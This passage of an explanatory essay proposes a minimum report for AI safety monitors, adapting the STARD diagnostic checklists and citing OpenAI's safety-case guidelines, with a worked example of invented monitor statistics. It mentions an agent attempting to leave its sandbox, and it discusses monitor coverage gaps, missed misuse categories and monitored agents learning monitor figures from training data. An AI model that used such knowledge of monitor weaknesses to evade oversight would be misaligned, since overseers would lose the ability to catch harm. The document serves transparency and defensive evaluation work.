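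Coverage of outside customers is narrower. A version of the system monitors their tool-using sessions with models that cross OpenAI's critical threshold for cybersecurity risk, but only on one of the company's two main programming interfaces. It can pause a conversation and alert business customers, but it doesn't routinely send cases to OpenAI's human reviewers. OpenAI has also agreed to keep no data from some customers, so the monitor may have access to less of the earlier conversation. OpenAI could count those sessions as covered even though the monitor is likely to detect less in them than in OpenAI's internal traffic.

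## What should a report on a detector contain?

Readers can't easily compare AI developers' published figures, because each developer chooses which rates to report and which denominators to use. Medical researchers have a checklist meant to prevent this problem. Much of it also applies to monitors, but it is designed for tests on patients and doesn't cover the work that alerts create.

### Checklists for diagnostic tests

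STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy) dates from 2003. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, published the current version, which has 30 items. The EQUATOR Network, which collects reporting guidelines for health research, hosts the list. Among other things, it asks researchers to state:

- what the test is for, and how they chose the patients
- the threshold, and whether they set it in advance
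- what the reference standard was, and whether the people applying it had seen the test's results
- how they handled unclear and missing results
- how severe the disease was in the patients who had it
- a table of test results against the reference standard, which for a yes-or-no test is the two-by-two table
- the accuracy estimates with their confidence intervals.

Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, extended the list to 40 items after consulting more than 240 people. According to *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol that follows the new list, 14 of the items are new and four are revised. Researchers must now say where the data came from, who labelled it, how experienced the labellers were, and which software version they used. They must also say whether the test data match the mix of cases expected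 in real use, and whether the system's outputs are stored so that others can audit them.

Neither list includes how many alerts the test will raise or who will deal with them. STARD mentions precision only as one of several measures that a study might report. A company could therefore satisfy every item with a test set in which half the examples were harmful, and still leave readers to work out that 99% of the monitor's alerts would be false in use.

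Compliance with STARD is uneven where nobody enforces it. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* checked 74 studies of bedside ultrasound and found that they reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items. Only five cited STARD in their methods.

Journals can make the checklist compulsory. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory* compares 39 articles that *Radiology* published in 2015 with 27 from 2019, when the journal required STARD. The share that stated their objectives and hypotheses rose from 31% to 59%, and the share that explained whether patients formed a consecutive, random or convenience series rose from 56% to 93%. Reporting of eligibility criteria hardly changed (82% and 85%). The samples are small, and reporting may have been improving anyway. *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* says evaluations found more complete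 reporting in the years after STARD came out.

A completed checklist also makes it easy to find omissions that a reader of the paper alone might not notice. One research team's copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, for a study that used sound recordings, has nine blank entries, including those for the intended sample size, the analysis of errors, and the availability of data and code.

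### Advice for search filters

Literature searchers have less guidance. Harbour and colleagues wrote in 2014 that there was no formal guidance on how to test a search filter or which measures to report. They recommended that testers describe their methods and gold standards clearly, and that anyone who adapts a filter to another database record the changes. Several of the comparisons they reviewed didn't name the search interface that some of the filters were written for.

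Lefebvre and colleagues mention a few tools for appraising filters and drew up their own procedures for running and reporting tests. They also found that, of 19 studies that tested a new or revised filter against an internal gold standard, all reported sensitivity and 16 reported precision. Only four translated precision into workload by giving the number needed to read.

The advice about adapting filters applies to monitors too. A developer who moves a monitoring prompt to a different language model has made a new detector, and the old error rates may not be accurate for it.

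### Legal duties

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires most online platforms that moderate content to publish, at least once a year, indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. Very large platforms must break these indicators down by official EU language.

The article doesn't define "rate of error", which could mean at least three things. For the monitor in the running example, it could be the 1% of harmless sessions wrongly flagged, the 10% of harmful sessions missed, or the 99.1% of alerts that are false. A company free to choose would probably publish the 1%. The duty also covers only moderation of users' content, so it doesn't apply to a monitor that watches a company's own agents in training.

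AI developers have other duties under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses and reduces severe risks from the models that those laws cover.

### OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and described its guidelines as initial. The guidelines don't bind other developers,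 but OpenAI appears to be acting on them. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* summarises what the guidelines say about monitoring. A developer should have:

- live monitoring with high recall
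- a priority alert that reaches someone on call and automatically pauses the run before it does harm
- agent transcripts stored so that nobody can alter them.

The last of these resembles the STARD-AI item on auditable outputs. "High recall" is a weak requirement unless the developer specifies a number and also limits false alarms. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't apply to models that staff or customers are already using.

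OpenAI has set one standard that can be checked. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), when a monitor reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't. With a deadline like this, the number of staff needed depends on the false-positive rate. If the deadline applied to every alert in the running example, about 210 alerts would arrive each half-hour, and at five minutes each, the company would need 35 reviewers on duty day and night. OpenAI can hope to meet the deadline because it applies only to the most serious alerts.

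In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi praised the guidelines but thought they should count a misalignment incident as soon as an agent intends or attempts one, even if a safeguard stops it. This choice affects the error rates as well as the count of incidents. If an agent tries and fails to leave its sandbox, an alert about the attempt is a true positive under thezvi's definition but a false positive if only completed escapes count.

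thezvi also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Agreeing on what counts as a true case would be a sensible early task for it, because companies' error rates can't be compared without a shared definition.

### A minimum report

The table lists the minimum a report on a monitor should contain. Items in the middle column have a published basis, mostly in STARD. Items in the right-hand column are inferences from the evidence on search filters, hospital alerts and AI monitors.

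| Item | Published basis | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose and definition of a true case | STARD | Whether attempts and refused requests count |
| 2. Unit of analysis | STARD-AI, in part: criteria for selecting both participants and data | A single named unit for every rate |
| 3. Coverage | None | Share of all traffic that the monitor reads |
| 4. Detector version and test data | STARD and STARD-AI | — |
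| 5. Reference standard | STARD and STARD-AI | — |
| 6. Threshold and how it was set | STARD | — |
| 7. The four raw counts | STARD | — |
| 8. Sensitivity and false-positive rate, with intervals | STARD asks for accuracy estimates with intervals | That both rates must appear, at the same threshold |
| 9. Precision at stated base rates | STARD offers precision as an option | Several base rates |
| 10. Alerts per day | None | All of it |
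| 11. Review capacity | None | Alerts that people can read, and how quickly |
| 12. How misses were sought | STARD, in part: missing reference results | A random sample of unflagged items |
| 13. Results by severity and subgroup | STARD asks how severe the cases were; STARD-AI asks for any fairness analysis | Separate error rates for each group |

Most of the inferred items are missing from STARD because a clinic doesn't need them. A diagnostic study usually has one result per patient, so the unit is obvious. It also has a list of the patients who took part, whereas an AI company can run agents without monitoring them, as OpenAI did in July 2026. And doctors generally order a test for someone they already suspect is ill, so positive results rarely overwhelm them, though hospital sepsis models are an exception.

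Raw counts are the most valuable item in the report for the space they take up. Readers can use them to calculate sensitivity and the false-positive rate, check the confidence intervals, and work out precision at any base rate they think plausible.

### The report for the running example

Suppose the company in the running example reports on its monitor after a month of use. The company doesn't know that 100 sessions a day are harmful. It can pay people to review 500 alerts a day, which it picks at random. All the test results below are invented.

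| Item | What the company reports | What it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose and true case | To find misuse so that staff can close accounts. A session is harmful if the agent takes at least one step that the policy forbids. Refused requests don't count. | How many harmful requests the agents refuse |
| 2. Unit | One session | How many users are behind the harmful sessions |
| 3. Coverage | All 1,000,000 sessions a day, checked against billing records | Whether any agents run without being billed |
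| 4. Version and test data | Third version of the monitor. 300 harmful sessions written by testers, and 20,000 real sessions chosen at random. | Whether real misuse is harder to detect than the testers' sessions |
| 5. Reference standard | Two people labelled the testers' sessions without seeing the monitor's scores. For the real sessions, people read the 202 that the monitor flagged. They found two harmful and excluded them from the counts. | Whether any of the unflagged real sessions, all counted as harmless, were harmful |
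| 6. Threshold | Set before the test, on other sessions, for a false-positive rate of 1% | Whether the rate will hold as traffic changes |
| 7. Counts | TP 270, FN 30, FP 200, TN 19,798 | — |
| 8. Rates | Sensitivity 90% (95% interval 86% to 93%). False-positive rate 1.0% (0.87% to 1.15%). | Sensitivity to people who adapt to the monitor |
| 9. Precision | 0.09%, 0.89% or 8.3% if one session in 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000 is harmful. Of 15,000 real alerts reviewed, 134 were true (0.89%, interval 0.75% to 1.06%). | The true base rate |
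| 10. Alerts | 10,089 a day on average | How the number will change with the next model |
| 11. Review capacity | 500 alerts a day, at five minutes each | Which of the other 9,589 are true |
| 12. Search for misses | People read 3,000 unflagged real sessions, chosen at random, and found none harmful | Whether the monitor misses no sessions a day or up to about 990 |
| 13. Severity | Worst harms: 28 of 40 detected (70%, interval 55% to 82%). Other harms: 242 of 260 (93%). | Sensitivity to each kind of severe harm |
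| 13. Subgroups | False alerts on 60 of 300 harmless sessions by security professionals (20%) and on 140 of 19,698 others (0.7%) | Rates for other groups |

The report shows that people read only one alert in 20, so they find only four or five of the harmful sessions that the monitor flags each day. A press release would probably mention only the 90%, which would mislead readers.

The 90% figure also comes only from sessions that testers wrote. The only direct evidence about misses in real traffic is the sample of 3,000 unflagged sessions. It contained no misses, which by the rule of three is consistent with up to 990 misses a day. With that many misses, the monitor's real sensitivity would be about 8%. It is probably much higher, but the company's confidence depends on how realistic the testers' sessions were, not on the sample.

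The combined figure mostly reflects performance on the less serious harms. The monitor missed 30% of the worst cases in the test and 7% of the others.

The table does not include timing. This monitor is used to find accounts to close, so a late alert is still useful. For a monitor meant to interrupt an agent, the company should also report how long after the first harmful step the alert arrives, and how often it arrives before there is anything to stop.

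### Does disclosure help attackers?

A thorough report might show attackers what a monitor misses, but some items reveal more than others. If attackers read that the monitor catches 90% of test cases, they learn that some attempts get through but not which ones. The threshold is of little use to someone who can't see the scores. Coverage is more dangerous to report, because attackers can go to the products listed as unmonitored. A breakdown by kind of misuse is also more dangerous. If the monitor catches nine kinds of request and always misses a tenth kind, anyone who reads the breakdown can see the gap.

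Secrecy protects a monitor only if attackers can't find its gaps themselves. When a classifier blocks requests immediately, an attacker learns from each attempt whether it worked, so published figures add little. A monitor that silently alerts staff gives no such feedback, so the case for withholding its figures is stronger. The monitored agents might also learn the figures, since a company may train later models on documents that describe the monitor.

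A company can publish the totals and give the details to auditors in confidence. In the running example, it could publish everything in the table except the coverage gaps and the kinds of severe harm that the monitor misses. It could also give the figure for the worst harms as "between half and four-fifths" instead of "70%", and publish specific weaknesses after it has fixed them. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research inspect a monitoring system for three weeks without publishing the system's prompts.

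A weakness of confidential review is that the public must trust the reviewer. OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group may review its safety decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Both can see confidential figures, but neither is independent of the organisation. An outside auditor should at least publish which of the 13 items it checked, what it was refused and who paid for the work. STARD already asks researchers to name their funders and explain the funders' role.

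On balance, the security risk justifies withholding a few rows of the report, but not the false-positive rate or the number of alerts per day, because an attacker can't learn from either what the monitor misses.

### If nobody knows the base rate

Before deployment, a company can only guess how common harm will be, so it should give precision at several base rates, as in the table. It can also turn the question round and report the base rate at which the monitor would become useful. To reach a precision t, the base rate p must satisfy:

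p / (1 − p) = t / (1 − t) × F / S

If a detector has a sensitivity (S) of 90% and a false-positive rate (F) of 1%, at least one alert in ten will be true only if at least one session in about 810 is harmful. A reader who believes harm is far rarer than that can conclude, without knowing the exact rate, that most reviews will be of false alerts.

Once the monitor is running, the company can find its precision without knowing the base rate by having people read a random sample of alerts, as in the worked example, and count the true ones. The 134 true alerts among 15,000 imply that the monitor flags between 76 and 107 harmful sessions a day, so the traffic must contain at least that many. The upper limit on harmful sessions stays uncertain because it depends on how many the monitor misses.

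### The cost of reporting

Several items take almost no work to report, since a company that runs a monitor already knows its threshold, its daily alerts and how many reviewers it employs. Most of the work is labelling. In the worked example, reading the 202 flagged test sessions takes about 17 hours, having two people label the testers' 300 sessions takes 50, and reading the 3,000 unflagged sessions takes 250. The total is about 320 hours, plus the time to write the harmful sessions. The company's reviewers already spend about 1,250 hours a month on alerts, so a yearly report would add roughly 2% to their work.

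Searching for misses is the expensive part, and a small developer may be unable to afford a useful sample.

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds 20% to the computing used by the models it watches, as Help Net Security reports. A company that spends that much on monitoring can probably also afford to measure how well the monitoring works.

A developer that lacks the resources for an item can say so in the report. The EQUATOR Network tells researchers who leave out a STARD item to explain why, and the same rule would suit reports on monitors. A one-line statement such as "We have not looked for misses" would stop readers from assuming that someone had looked.

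The risk to a company's reputation is harder to deal with. A company that reports 70% sensitivity to the worst harms will look worse than a competitor that reports nothing, even if the competitor's monitor is poorer. Voluntary reporting therefore favours companies that measure little or publish only their best figures. Requiring every developer to report would remove much of that advantage, and the experience of *Radiology* suggests that requirements can improve reporting, though unevenly.
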